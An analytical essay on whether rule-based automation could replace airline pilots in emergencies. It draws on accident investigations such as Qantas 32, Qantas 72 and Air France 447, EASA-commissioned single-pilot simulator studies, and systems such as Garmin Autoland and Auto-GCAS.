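An engine on Qantas 32 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) traced the failure to an oil pipe whose wall was too thin. The pipe cracked, the leaking oil caught fire, and the heat separated a turbine disc from its shaft. The disc then spun faster until it broke apart.

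Debris damaged about 650 wires, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and warnings filled the crew's display. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* reports more than 50 warnings. Two of the other engines were in a degraded mode, the wing slats and automatic landing system did not work, the crew had only partial use of the ailerons, and there were several messages each about the brakes and fuel.

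That last failure suggests that a pilotless aircraft can't always rely on landing itself when something goes wrong. The landing system must survive whatever caused the emergency, and here a single burst engine disabled it along with much else. Designers could give the system its own wiring, routed well away from the rest, and they would have to show that no likely pattern of debris could cut every route.

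It is less clear how much the crew had to improvise. In the familiar account, they succeeded by disregarding bad advice from the computers, but in its summary the ATSB credits them with "completing the required actions for the multitude of system failures". Both could be accurate if most of the messages had a suitable procedure and a few did not. Researchers could use the ATSB's published timeline of the messages and the crew's work on them to count how many required judgement.

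The flight also had more pilots than usual to share the work. CAPA's *ATSB* lists five flight crew on board, so the rescue is little evidence of what two pilots could have managed, let alone one. Software can process 50 messages at once without being overloaded, but it has to work out which are false when the wires carrying them are damaged.

Rolls-Royce, which made the engine, later updated the control software to shut the engine down before a disc can reach a dangerous speed. The update should stop that particular failure before it causes such extensive damage, but it would not help an aircraft that had already lost 650 wires.

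### Two A330s with bad air data

Qantas 72 was flying level at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units, which measure airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, began sending occasional wildly wrong values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. Two minutes later, the flight computers pitched the nose down so abruptly that passengers not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured.

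ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how this got past the safeguards. The computers averaged the angle of attack from two of the units and used the third as a check. If one value suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but not when another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had failed to reveal the weakness.

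The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first. The captain flew by hand from then on, using the standby instruments because his display was unreliable. The crew called the airline's maintenance staff by satellite phone, who suggested switching off a flight computer. Doing so changed nothing. Nobody worked out the cause during the flight. The crew landed at Learmonth, Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

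The crew ended the emergency without diagnosing it, and supporters of a simple fallback say a machine could do the same. Some of what the crew did would also be easy to automate. Two of the three units were working normally, so comparing all three would have identified the bad one, and the fault stopped once someone switched the unit off and on again. The second autopilot was already returning the aircraft to its assigned altitude when the captain disconnected it after 15 seconds, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required.

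But the landing would have been difficult for many automatic systems. Faults in the satellite navigation equipment kept the crew from loading a satellite-guided approach, so they landed by sight in clear weather. They also had to control the cabin pressure and brakes by hand. An automatic system would have needed either a camera-based landing system or a radio beam at the airport. It would also have needed a way to receive information that people in the cabin needed a hospital.

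This was the only such dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely, so it graded the event hazardous and found the rate acceptable. One event in 28 million hours is about $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, below the limit of $10^{-7}$ for hazardous events. But with only one event, the 95 percent upper bound is about $4.7 / (2.8 \times 10^{7})$, or $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$, which is above the limit. The flight hours were therefore too few to confirm that the design met its target.

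Eight months later, another A330 lost its air data, and this time the crew crashed it. Air France 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. He kept pulling back for most of the descent. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, but none of the three recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

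The stall warning may have misled the pilots. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, raised the speed and set off the warning again.

The existing procedure for unreliable airspeed, holding a known pitch and thrust, could have saved Air France 447. The aircraft could still measure both, so fairly simple software could have followed the procedure until the airspeed readings returned. Supporters of automation can therefore cite the accident as one that software would have prevented, but the automation on board did not prevent it because its designers had chosen to give the crew control when the airspeed readings disagreed. A pilotless aircraft would have to keep flying in the conditions that made this autopilot disconnect.

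### A deliberate crash and an unexplained one

On Germanwings 9525, the co-pilot waited until the captain left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. No system on the aircraft had failed, and the autopilot flew it steadily into a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later.

This crash is the clearest example of an accident that removing the pilots on board would prevent. But it is also an argument against flying with one pilot, because it became possible when the second pilot left the cockpit. In reduced-crew operations, one pilot would be alone at the controls for hours. A pilot on the ground could still crash an aircraft deliberately, and might be commanding several at once.

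A rule could also have stopped this descent. The aircraft had a terrain map and gave terrain warnings, but it could not take control. Letting software overrule a pilot who is about to hit a mountain would help in such a case, but the software could also act on false data and overrule a pilot who is doing the right thing, as happened on the 737 MAX.

The facts about Air India 171 do not yet support either side. Republic World's *One Year On, Final Answers Elusive* (2026) recounts the preliminary report. Three seconds after lift-off, the two engine fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" within a second of each other. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The first switch moved back to "run" ten seconds later and the second four seconds after that. One engine had started to recover when the aircraft crashed into a hostel.

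Investigators have not said why the switches moved. The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026) describes two main theories, a pilot's action and a serious electrical or systems failure. An Italian newspaper had reported that India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau was about to blame an almost certainly intentional act. In February 2026, the bureau called reports that it had finished its investigation "incorrect and speculative", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No final conclusions in AI 171 crash probe’* (2026). Patel's *Final AI171 crash report only after full probe, international review* (2026) reports that the bureau was still analysing the evidence in June, on the first anniversary of the crash.

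Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) explains that the memory in the engine computers could show where the command to cut the fuel came from. An aircraft without pilots would not have crashed in that way if a pilot moved the switches, but one with similar wiring could have crashed too if an electrical fault was responsible.

### When improvisation becomes software

Several of these emergencies led to narrow solutions, none of which was on the aircraft that needed it. Less than four years after Sioux City, NASA landed an F-15 using a program that controlled the aircraft with engine thrust alone. Another program can now plan the kind of glide that Sullenberger had to judge by eye. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault on Qantas 72 and then redesigned the algorithm. After the Hudson landing, the NTSB asked regulators to require a checklist for losing both engines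 at low altitude.

Someone who believes that general intelligence is necessary can argue that these rules support their view, because engineers wrote each one after an emergency had shown them what to write. On this view, the machine will again have no rule when a new kind of emergency occurs, and somebody will have to improvise. The engineers also used general intelligence to write the rules, but they did so after the emergency and had more time.

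The opposing reading is that the task turned out to be narrow every time. Engine-only control is a feedback loop that NASA could have written before 1989, but nobody had decided to prepare for the loss of all hydraulics. On this reading, designers should focus more on effects than on causes, because there are far fewer capabilities an aircraft can lose than reasons for losing them. Nobody can list everything that might stop both engines, but a glide planner works whatever the cause. Engine-only control likewise works whether a fan disc or a missile cut the hydraulics.

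I find the second reading more convincing about the skills involved, but it doesn't dispose of the first.

Aircraft can still lose capabilities in many combinations. Qantas 32 completely lost some functions, such as the wing slats, while many other systems were only partly working. A separate program for each loss might not be enough when the losses interact.

The more often new kinds of emergency appear, the more a crew's ability to handle them matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews save half of the flights on which a new kind first appears, that an automated system saves none, and that engineers then fix the problem permanently. If one new kind appeared every five years among the world's large jets, the automated system would lose one flight per decade that a crew would have saved. Large jets now have about three fatal accidents a year, so even a modest reduction in pilot error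 would offset that loss. If ten new kinds appeared every year, the system would lose five such flights a year, more than it could offset even by preventing every accident that happens now.

The assumption that engineers fix each problem for good is optimistic. The abandoned engine-diagnosis projects show that a known need can go unmet for years, during which people could die in the same kind of emergency. When nobody has paid to install a solution, pilots can at least attempt one themselves.

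People on the ground might also do the reasoning, if there is time and the data link holds. United 232 flew for about 45 minutes after its failure, Qantas 72 for 50, and US Airways 1549 for three and a half. But the maintenance staff who advised the Qantas 72 crew could not find the fault, even though the aircraft was automatically sending them its failure messages. Remote experts would need better data, and a pilotless aircraft would still have to keep itself flying while they worked.

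### What cases leave out

These flights are famous because they were dramatic, which makes them a poor sample of emergencies. The sensor fault on Qantas 72 also occurred on two other flights, in 2006 and in December 2008. Neither led to a dive, and few people outside the industry have heard of them.

Cases also lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The ATSB could calculate one for its sensor fault because the manufacturers knew how many hours the units had run. Nobody keeps a similar count of how often crews have had to improvise.

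Hindsight also distorts these cases. Anyone reading about Air France 447 knows from the start that the aircraft stalled, but the crew had to work this out at night from instruments that had just been wrong. Specifying a program for an emergency is also easy after investigators have explained it, so claims that simple software would have saved a flight deserve some suspicion. A fairer comparison would give many crews and the software the same failure without warning and count how often each landed safely.

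## Simulator experiments with fewer pilots

A European research project gave several airline crews the same failures in a simulator, with one pilot at the controls when the trouble started, but did not test any software on those failures. EASA commissioned the project after aircraft manufacturers approached the agency about flying airliners with fewer pilots, and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the work from 2022 to 2025.

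Most of the project concerned the mild form of reduced-crew operation. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) describe a plan for one pilot to sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone for two to two and a half hours. They had to judge whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

Airliners already fly with only one alert pilot some of the time. European rules let a tired pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to wake up fully. Hilditch et al. (2020) followed 44 pilots at a long-haul airline and found that at least one pilot took such a nap on 46 percent of 239 flights. Flights with fewer pilots should therefore be compared with flights whose crews sometimes nap, although the new plan would leave one pilot alone for about three times as long.

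### A sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit for a simulated rest, and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. When the flying pilot called for help, the captain came back within a few minutes. The captain had not actually slept, so to imitate the grogginess of someone who has just woken up, he was not supposed to touch anything or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

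In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew reported that he was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally in critical condition. Meanwhile, strong crosswinds closed Lisbon airport. Four of the flying pilots called the captain back after the first or second report, and the other five waited until the last one.

The second scenario was set over the North Atlantic. One hydraulic system overheated, so the flying pilot had to switch off its pumps and call the captain. As the captain sat down, the other hydraulic system lost its fluid, and the aircraft displayed an instruction to land as soon as possible.

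Pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. The flying pilot's median rating was 3.0 before the captain was back on duty in the medical scenario, and 7.9 in the hydraulic one. Two pilots rated the hydraulic failure 10 and two rated it 0, although the events and the simulator were the same. Several pilots said that an older or less automated Airbus would have been much harder to handle, and that they depended on the autopilot, which kept working throughout.

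All nine flying pilots switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. In the medical scenario, a pilot diverted to Lisbon without realising that the airport had closed, and the crew discovered the mistake when he explained his decision to the captain.

A second pilot should catch this kind of error, but having two pilots did not always prevent mistakes in the experiment. In a different crew, the returning captain first chose Lisbon because he had missed the notice about the closure. Another crew, with both pilots in the cockpit, picked a very close airport, descended steeply, and never checked for an answer to its question about medical care there.

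In eight of the 18 runs, the flying pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty. Crews later changed four of those choices, but this is limited evidence for the value of a second opinion. Two of the changes were to London, about an hour further away than the alternatives, after the crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations. Reverse thrust still worked, so omitting it made the nearer runways look too short. The researchers could not establish whether the crews omitted it by mistake or as a precaution. If it was a mistake, two pilots made it together and the first officer's original choice was better.

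The experiment has no baseline, because no crew flew either scenario with both pilots on duty from the start. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain started helping before the required wait was over, so the workload ratings may understate how hard it would be to cope alone. Pilots told the researchers that the fixed wait "feels artificial", and some thought adrenaline would wake them faster.

Rutten and colleagues stress that nine crews are also too few to estimate an error rate. Even if 28 percent of pilots would mishandle the hydraulic checklist, there would be a 5 percent chance that all nine got it right. The autopilot example above required pilots to recover from all but one in 10,000 failures. Showing that a lone pilot can do this would take about 30,000 runs without an error.

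A simulator also cannot reproduce the awkwardness of waking the captain for nothing. Many participants mentioned this, and some said they would have waited longer on a real flight. Participants also worried about how airlines might use the new arrangement. If regulators allowed longer flights because pilots could sleep on the way, calling a colleague back early might mean that the crew could not legally reach its destination. The final report found little economic benefit unless regulators allow these longer flights, which would also put the most pressure on the pilot flying alone.

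### Waking up to an engine fire

The A350 tests left out sleep, which was the subject of a second experiment at the German Aerospace Centre in Braunschweig. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) examined how well a pilot performs during sleep inertia, the temporary impairment of thinking just after waking. They planned to test ten crews twice each, but recruitment was difficult, so they tested five crews once each.

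Five crews arrived at three in the morning for an experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator. At 6:30 the first officer lay back to sleep, with electrodes on his face to record his sleep, while the captain flew. For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full rest period of two and a half hours, and the fire came 40 minutes after that, when the effects of sleep should have worn off.

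Crews with a pilot who had just been woken suddenly completed the fire checklist as fast as the others. But one of the three woken pilots considered himself unfit to act, so his captain had to do the work alone, which took more effort. Crews also said it was hard to resume working as a team. With three crews in one group and two in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference in speed, so the similar times are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. Other research has found that its effects can last up to 35 minutes.

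The experiment raised at least as many concerns about the pilot who stayed awake. Captains were more tired and more bored while alone than before or after. According to the final report, four of the five crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start probably contributed, but long-haul pilots often fly at such hours. Marsman, Karwal and Simons (2024) had reviewed earlier research on fatigue and boredom in *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* and found little evidence about being alone in a cockpit for that long.

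### When the only pilot is unwell

The project also surveyed European pilots about incapacitation, which means being unable to fly properly for any reason, such as illness or exhaustion. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) covers about 6,300 responses, 4,161 of them about incapacitation or impairment. On average, pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. Fatigue was the most common kind.

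That rate is surprisingly high, but the survey did not define "subtle", and it relied on the memories of people who chose to answer. The rate probably includes many pilots who were just very tired, and it leaves out every case that the other pilot failed to notice. Sudden, complete incapacitation is much rarer. The final report puts its probability at around one in a million for airline pilots aged 55 to 65, but does not give the period.

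A second pilot protects very effectively against complete incapacitation. American accident data from 1980 to 1989 include 51 cases on scheduled airliners, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter flights and similar operations had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Those aircraft had no automatic landing system, so the figures show that a lone pilot needs a backup, but not that the backup must be human.

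The same figures suggest how reliable the backup would have to be. Suppose that complete incapacitation occurs once in a million flight hours, and that regulators applied their limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours. The system that detects the problem and lands the aircraft could then fail in at most one case in 1,000:

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

About 3,000 realistic trials without a failure would support that claim with 95 percent confidence. This is a far easier test than 3 billion hours of flying, because the machine is rarely needed. The machine must be more reliable if it has to take over from the human more often. If it also had to take over in every subtle case in the survey, at two per 1,000 hours, it could fail only once in two million takeovers.

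Rutten and colleagues conclude that an airliner flown by one pilot from gate to gate "must be capable of autonomous flight". During take-off and landing, the system would have to detect the pilot's incapacitation almost instantly. It would then have to abort or complete the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. The pilot would mainly be there to make decisions in unforeseen situations, after hours of monitoring a system that needed no help.

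They also consider using someone else on board, such as a trained flight attendant, as a backup pilot, but that person would need to be on every flight and stay in practice. A pilot on the ground could also help, but this would require a secure link, and that pilot may be just as bored.

### What the study failed to demonstrate

EASA accepted that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits and "within the limits of the research". The researchers had no accident rates to compare, and both experiments were too small to provide any, so they did not show that the plan was unsafe.

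More importantly, manufacturers gave the researchers no details of the systems they planned to add to monitor the pilot, reduce workload and help with failures. Airbus had presented its general aims in 2022, including managing drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit and allowing safe toilet breaks. The final report repeatedly says that the researchers could not estimate how effective the new systems would be without more detail. The manufacturers may have good solutions, but a regulator can't approve a design based on unpublished ones, and those asking for the change must show that it is safe.

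The study is most useful as a list of what the second pilot does. The table below adds a judgement about whether written rules could provide each of these functions.

| What the second pilot provides | Could rules supply it? |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a colleague has collapsed | Mostly. The aircraft could ask for a response at intervals, at the risk of false alarms |
| Noticing confusion, illness or drowsiness | Only in part. Cameras and learned components might help, but none is yet good enough |
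| Checking predictable actions, such as switching off a pump | Yes |
| Checking a landing calculation | Yes, if the aircraft passes its known failures to the program |
| Questioning the choice of a diversion airport | In part. Rules can compare weather and runways, but medical care and a changing situation are harder |
| Sharing the work after a failure | Mostly, through guided checklists and automatic actions |
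| Taking over at once | Yes for keeping the aircraft stable, but a sleeping colleague cannot replace this |

Drowsiness detection is the hardest task to automate. In a 1971 study in which pilots feigned subtle incapacitation, their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of a minute and a half. A human co-pilot can see that someone is sweating or making odd inputs, and can ask what is wrong. Software that monitors the controls gets little information during a quiet cruise. Pilots are likely to reject sensors attached to their bodies. A flight attendant who looks in every 15 minutes would often be too late, and cargo flights usually have no flight attendants.

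After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask in that time. Healthy pilots also go to the toilet about every two hours, but the flying pilot is alone for two and a half. If the flying pilot cannot wait and leaves the seat, the only other pilot is still half asleep.

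Journalists disagreed about how much the outcome changed. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* treated it as a pause, while Dubois's *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate* called it "a change of heart". EASA said it had expected the outcome. The agency plans to focus on new cockpit technology in two-pilot aircraft, and to consider smaller crews only if that technology is shown to improve safety there.

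### From one pilot to none

These experiments provide limited evidence for or against pilotless aircraft. Many of the problems they found exist only because a human is still in command, such as falling asleep, getting bored, needing the toilet or hesitating to wake the captain. The failure to demonstrate equivalent safety with one pilot is therefore not evidence that an aircraft with none would be even less safe.

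The experiments also did not test whether general intelligence is necessary. The hydraulic failure was serious, but the aircraft identified it and displayed the checklists. Several crews said that a vaguer failure would have been harder. The difficult part was choosing an airport, and the pilots suggested a program that would compare weather and landing distances and recommend one. A rule-based program might well have chosen better than the crews who flew on to London. The researchers say that current automation cannot match a trained pilot's judgement in an unpredictable emergency, but they base this on earlier literature and did not test it.

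A single pilot could be the worst arrangement. The aircraft would need nearly all the automation of a pilotless one, and it would keep many of the risks of human error, with no second pilot to catch mistakes. But the pilot might save a flight in a situation the automation's designers had not anticipated. Nobody knows whether lone pilots would save more flights this way than they would crash, because the European study measured neither.

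Flights with two pilots could provide most of the experience engineers would gain from single-pilot flight, which some people defend as a necessary step towards removing the pilot because it would let engineers learn gradually. The automation could recommend a diversion airport on every flight, and engineers could compare its choice with the crew's. They could also test a pilot monitor for false alarms and let the aircraft land itself while both pilots watched. Single-pilot flights would add information about how people behave when alone, which matters if the industry intends to stop at one pilot but is of little use for aircraft without pilots.

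## Automatic and uncrewed aircraft in service

Airliners have landed automatically since the 1960s, with both pilots watching. More recently, an Embraer became the first commercial aeroplane approved for automatic take-off (DeGeurin, 2026, *World's first commercial airplane gets OK for auto takeoff*). Rule-based automation also warns crews of possible collisions, pulls fighters out of dives and lands light aircraft whose pilots have collapsed.

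### Landing in fog

In thick fog a pilot may not see the runway in time to land by hand, so the autopilot follows two radio beams from the ground, one marking the runway's centreline and the other the descent path. Receivers on the aircraft measure how far it has strayed from each beam, and the autopilot steers it back. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter becomes the main guide. At set heights the system raises the nose to soften the touchdown and closes the throttles, and on many aircraft it then steers along the runway until the aircraft stops.

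A fault in the last few seconds of an automatic landing could be fatal. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) gives rules for two kinds of system. A fail-passive system has to detect its own fault and disconnect before the fault noticeably disturbs the flight path. The pilot then lands by hand or goes around. A fail-operational system has to complete the landing despite the fault.

To do that, it needs redundant channels. The FAA's *AC 120-28B*, guidance from the 1970s that has since been replaced, describes a typical arrangement of two autopilots that each monitor themselves, for example with a pair of computers that compare results. If the two computers disagree, that autopilot disconnects and the other keeps flying the aircraft.

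If a first failure occurs above a set height, called the alert height, the aircraft goes around; below it, the remaining channel completes the landing. EASA requires that channel to be fail-passive, so that a second fault would disconnect it cleanly.

Landing systems that rely more on the crew are allowed to fail more often. Below the height at which the crew decides whether to continue, a fail-passive system may lose its ability to land automatically once in every 1,000 approaches. If a pilotless aircraft used such a system on every flight and crashed each time the system failed, there could be 1,000 crashes per million flights, nearly 5,000 times IATA's fatal accident rate for 2025. Total loss of a fail-operational system below the alert height must be "extremely remote", which elsewhere in the European rules means no more than about once in ten million flight hours.

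EASA also asks manufacturers to show what happens when something other than the autopilot fails. If the system controls the rudder, it must be able to land or go around without the pilot's help after any single engine fails during the approach. Rules can therefore require automation to handle an emergency at one of the worst moments of a flight, provided that engineers have identified that emergency in advance.

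The crew still chooses the airport, obtains clearance, sets up the approach, and decides whether the weather and the aircraft's condition permit an automatic landing. The runway also needs the right equipment, which is one reason an airliner can't use automatic landing as a fallback everywhere.

### Avoiding other aircraft and the ground

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which sends signals to other aircraft's transponders, radios that reply with information such as altitude. TCAS calculates another aircraft's distance from the delay in its reply, then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time before they meet. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the time falls to about 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft coordinate by radio so that their instructions don't conflict.

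In most cockpits, the collision-avoidance system TCAS only issues instructions, which a pilot has to carry out. Over southern Germany in 2002, TCAS told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while a controller told them to descend. The crew followed the controller and collided with a cargo jet that was descending on the instructions of its own TCAS, killing 71 people. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would probably have avoided the collision. Some Airbus airliners can now fly the manoeuvre on autopilot, which removes the pilot's delay and the temptation to do something else.

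In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with a system that has more authority, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which it credits with saving at least ten pilots. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path would barely clear the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of the dive that followed.

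The program needs only the aircraft's position, the location of the ground and how fast the aircraft can recover. It doesn't have to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Because it acts only at the last moment, it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

An airliner could not wait as long, because its structure has to withstand only about 2.5 times the force of gravity. In a pull-up at speed $v$ from a dive at angle $\gamma$, the height lost is roughly

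$$\frac{v^2\,(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)\,g},$$

where $n$ is the load on the aircraft as a multiple of gravity. In a 30-degree dive at 390 knots, that comes to about 450 feet for a pull-up at $n = 5$ and 1,200 feet at $n = 2.5$. An airliner's system would have to act earlier, when the pilot might still have a good reason for the descent. It would also depend on correct data, as MCAS did.

### What Garmin's Autoland does

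Garmin's Autoland lands an aircraft automatically and makes some of the decisions that the crew would make on an airliner. Regulators first certified it in May 2020, on the single-engined Piper M600. According to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, a Boeing 777 needs a radio beam at the airport and two pilots to land automatically, whereas the M600 needs only a satellite-guided approach, which thousands of American airports have.

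A pilot or passenger can start the system with a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice about the first certified versions, describes two automatic triggers. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it and checks whether the pilot responds. If cabin pressure fails, a separate mode first brings the aircraft down to thicker air, and then the system checks for a response. In both cases, Autoland takes over if the pilot doesn't respond.

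It then chooses an airport. Garmin's engineers weighted factors such as fuel, runway length, weather, terrain and whether the airport has a control tower, and the program ranks the options by score. Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland* reports that this takes at most 0.8 seconds, and that test pilots checked the program's choices against their own judgement. Such a decision seemed hard to turn into a software requirement, but Garmin did it by writing down what pilots consider and having pilots tune the result, so the difficult judgements were worked out in advance.

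According to Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, the program searches for suitable airports within 200 nautical miles and also considers the planned destination. If the weather at the chosen airport becomes too bad, the program picks another. If it finds no suitable airport, it keeps flying and searching, and climbs if it needs to clear terrain. Franklin sees almost no chance of the search failing in Europe, but it could fail over an ocean.

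Autoland sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a Mayday on the last frequency the pilot used. It then waits 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic, before announcing "pilot incapacitation", its position, its chosen runway and the minutes until landing. It repeats messages on the emergency frequency and also uses the local frequency near the airport. It waits for a gap in radio traffic before transmitting, but cannot act on controllers' replies. A passenger in a front seat can talk to the controller by following instructions on the screens.

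To land, the system flies the published approach, lowers the landing gear and flaps, flares, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. The aircraft stays on the runway, and its radio broadcasts a warning to other pilots that it is there.

According to the FAA, Autoland does not check for other aircraft and is not linked to the collision-avoidance system, TCAS. It does not take account of notices about closed or shortened runways, and has no information about vehicles or people on them. It may land against the flow of traffic. If the satellite signal fails, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. Franklin adds that the system may not work after a mechanical fault or when the fuel has run out.

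Garmin could leave out these duties because controllers clear the airspace and other pilots wait for a few minutes. An airport can do this for one aircraft in an emergency but not for every arrival, so a pilotless aircraft in routine service would need another way to follow instructions and avoid traffic.

### The first emergency

Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, in a situation its designers had only partly planned for. A twin-engined King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed.

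Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator's chief executive said they chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They monitored it and were ready to take over. He also said the pilots couldn't keep only the parts of the system they wanted and do the rest themselves.

Autoland still broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, because it had no message for two conscious pilots who chose to let the computer fly. A pilot in another aircraft heard one of the crew make a couple of calls through what sounded like an oxygen mask, and then nothing more. The tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway, and closed the airport to other aircraft. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot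 had lost communication with air traffic control.

The landing is a good example of how a fixed fallback can work. The system could respond without identifying why the cabin had lost pressure, because landing ended the emergency. But the aircraft could still fly normally, the wind at the airport was only six knots, and two pilots were ready to correct a mistake.

One success is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that worked only once in 20 attempts would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding the first time. Garmin had completed 800 test flights by the spring of 2019, according to Twin & Turbine, but even 800 perfect automatic landings would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 270. Under the earlier estimate for a single-pilot airliner, the backup could fail at most once in 1,000 uses.

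*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported in October that the Colorado flight was still the only recorded activation in real use. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* lists four models certified in 2026, including the first twin-engined jets. Because pilots rarely collapse, even several thousand aircraft may take many years to produce a hundred activations. Autoland can save lives in a light aircraft with one pilot even if it fails fairly often, because the aircraft would usually crash without it if the pilot collapsed.

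### Aircraft with no pilot on board

Companies that want to remove the pilot from every flight must handle the duties that Autoland leaves to others. The table covers six designs. The details for Pyka, Reliable Robotics and Merlin come mainly from Capital FM's *Will self-flying planes transform the skies?*, a September 2026 BBC report, and those for Elroy Air from Popa's *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* (2026). NBAA describes Wisk's plans.

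| Aircraft | Operating domain | Humans who remain | Approval and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyka crop sprayer | Mapped farmland, at very low height | Ground operator and visual observer | Approved for commercial spraying in Brazil, and in the United States since 2025 |
| EHang EH216-S, two passengers | Short, low flights on set routes in China | Staff at a ground control centre | Chinese type certificate in October 2023; first operators certified in March 2025 |
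| Reliable Robotics' Cessna 208B Caravan | Regional cargo | Safety pilot in tests, later a remote pilot | In testing; seeking FAA certification |
| Wisk air taxi | Planned passenger flights over cities | Ground operator for up to three aircraft | In development |
| Merlin's converted aircraft | Military transport first, then commercial cargo | Safety pilot, with crews shrinking from two to one to none | In testing; seeking certification |
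| Elroy Air Chaparral | Cargo flights from one Louisiana airport | Air traffic controllers, with nobody on board | Flew for a week in August 2026 under a federal pilot programme |

Pyka's autonomous sprayer shows how much a narrow operating domain can simplify flying without a pilot. The aircraft is electric, has a wingspan of 11.5 metres and carries up to 300 litres of spray for about 35 minutes. Engineers mark the field on a computer, and the software plans a route around already mapped obstacles, such as power lines. The aircraft lands when its tank is nearly empty and, once refilled, resumes where it stopped. About a dozen operate in Brazil. Capital FM describes the sprayer as the largest autonomous fixed-wing aircraft approved for civilian commercial use in the United States.

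The place matters as much as the software. For an aircraft with nobody on board, the expected number of people killed on the ground per flight hour is roughly

$$\text{crash rate} \times \text{area hit} \times \text{people per unit of area}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an aircraft crashes once in 10,000 hours, that the wreck covers 0.001 square kilometres, and that everyone in that area dies. It would then kill an average of one person every ten million hours over farmland with one person per square kilometre, and one every 2,000 hours over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. A regulator could therefore approve the aircraft for flights over farmland without evidence that it is nearly as reliable as an airliner. Restricting where it flies would not protect passengers in the same way, because they are on board wherever it crashes.

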